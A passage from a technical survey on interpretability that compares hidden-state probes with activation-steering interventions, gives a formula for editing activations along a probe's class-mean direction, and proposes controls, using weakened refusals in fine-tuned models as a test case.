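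Information can also affect an answer when probes fail to find it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which adding a vector steered the output in five of 72 combinations of task and model, even though the logit lens, a trained variant of it and a two-layer probe had all failed to read the answer in those cases.

### Evidence for a claim about mechanism

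The layer where a probe scores best can't establish the mechanistic claim that a model computes a property by a certain layer and token and that later layers use it to choose the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B told two tasks apart perfectly at all 32 layers, because the tasks used different words. An intervention on the model had its largest effect at layer 5.

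A closer test would change the probe's reading and as little else as possible. Take two inputs x and x′ that differ in the property but have similar wording. Let w be the probe's weights and m the difference between the class means. Then move the activation for x along m until the probe gives it the score of x′:

h′ = h(x) + [w · (h(x′) − h(x)) / (w · m)] m

Moving along m is safer than moving along w, because the trained probe's weights w also correct for noise, and so may point partly in directions where the classes hardly differ. If the model uses the property, the move should shift its answer towards its answer for x′.

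Two comparisons would make the effect of an edit along the probe's direction interpretable. An edit of the same size in a random direction measures how much any disturbance of that size changes the answer. Replacing the whole activation measures the total effect of the information at that point, and the share of this effect that the probe-direction edit reproduces indicates how much of that information the probe has found. Repeating both comparisons at every layer and token would show where edits change the answer, which could then be compared with where the probe succeeds. A failed edit at one layer still wouldn't show that the model ignores the information, since the model may also hold it elsewhere.

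An edit could succeed by changing something that accompanies the property, such as a general tendency to say "True", rather than the property itself. The task should therefore be one where the two explanations predict different answers. Reply inversion does this for harm and refusing words.

Researchers can also train probes on labels that record the result of an intervention. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether moving an activation from a run with written reasoning into a run without it will recover the correct answer. The move recovered the answer for 17% of activations in Llama-3.1-8B and 28% in Qwen2.5-7B. Such a probe predicts which activations have an effect, but researchers still need to test the direction it finds.

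Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models would suit the fuller test. At the template's last token, the representations of harmful requests that these models answered had drifted towards those of harmless requests. If moving them back by the same amount restored the refusals, and a random shift of the same size did not, the probe would have found part of how the model refuses. If the refusals did not return even when the edit covered several layers, the drift would more likely be a side effect of whatever had weakened them.
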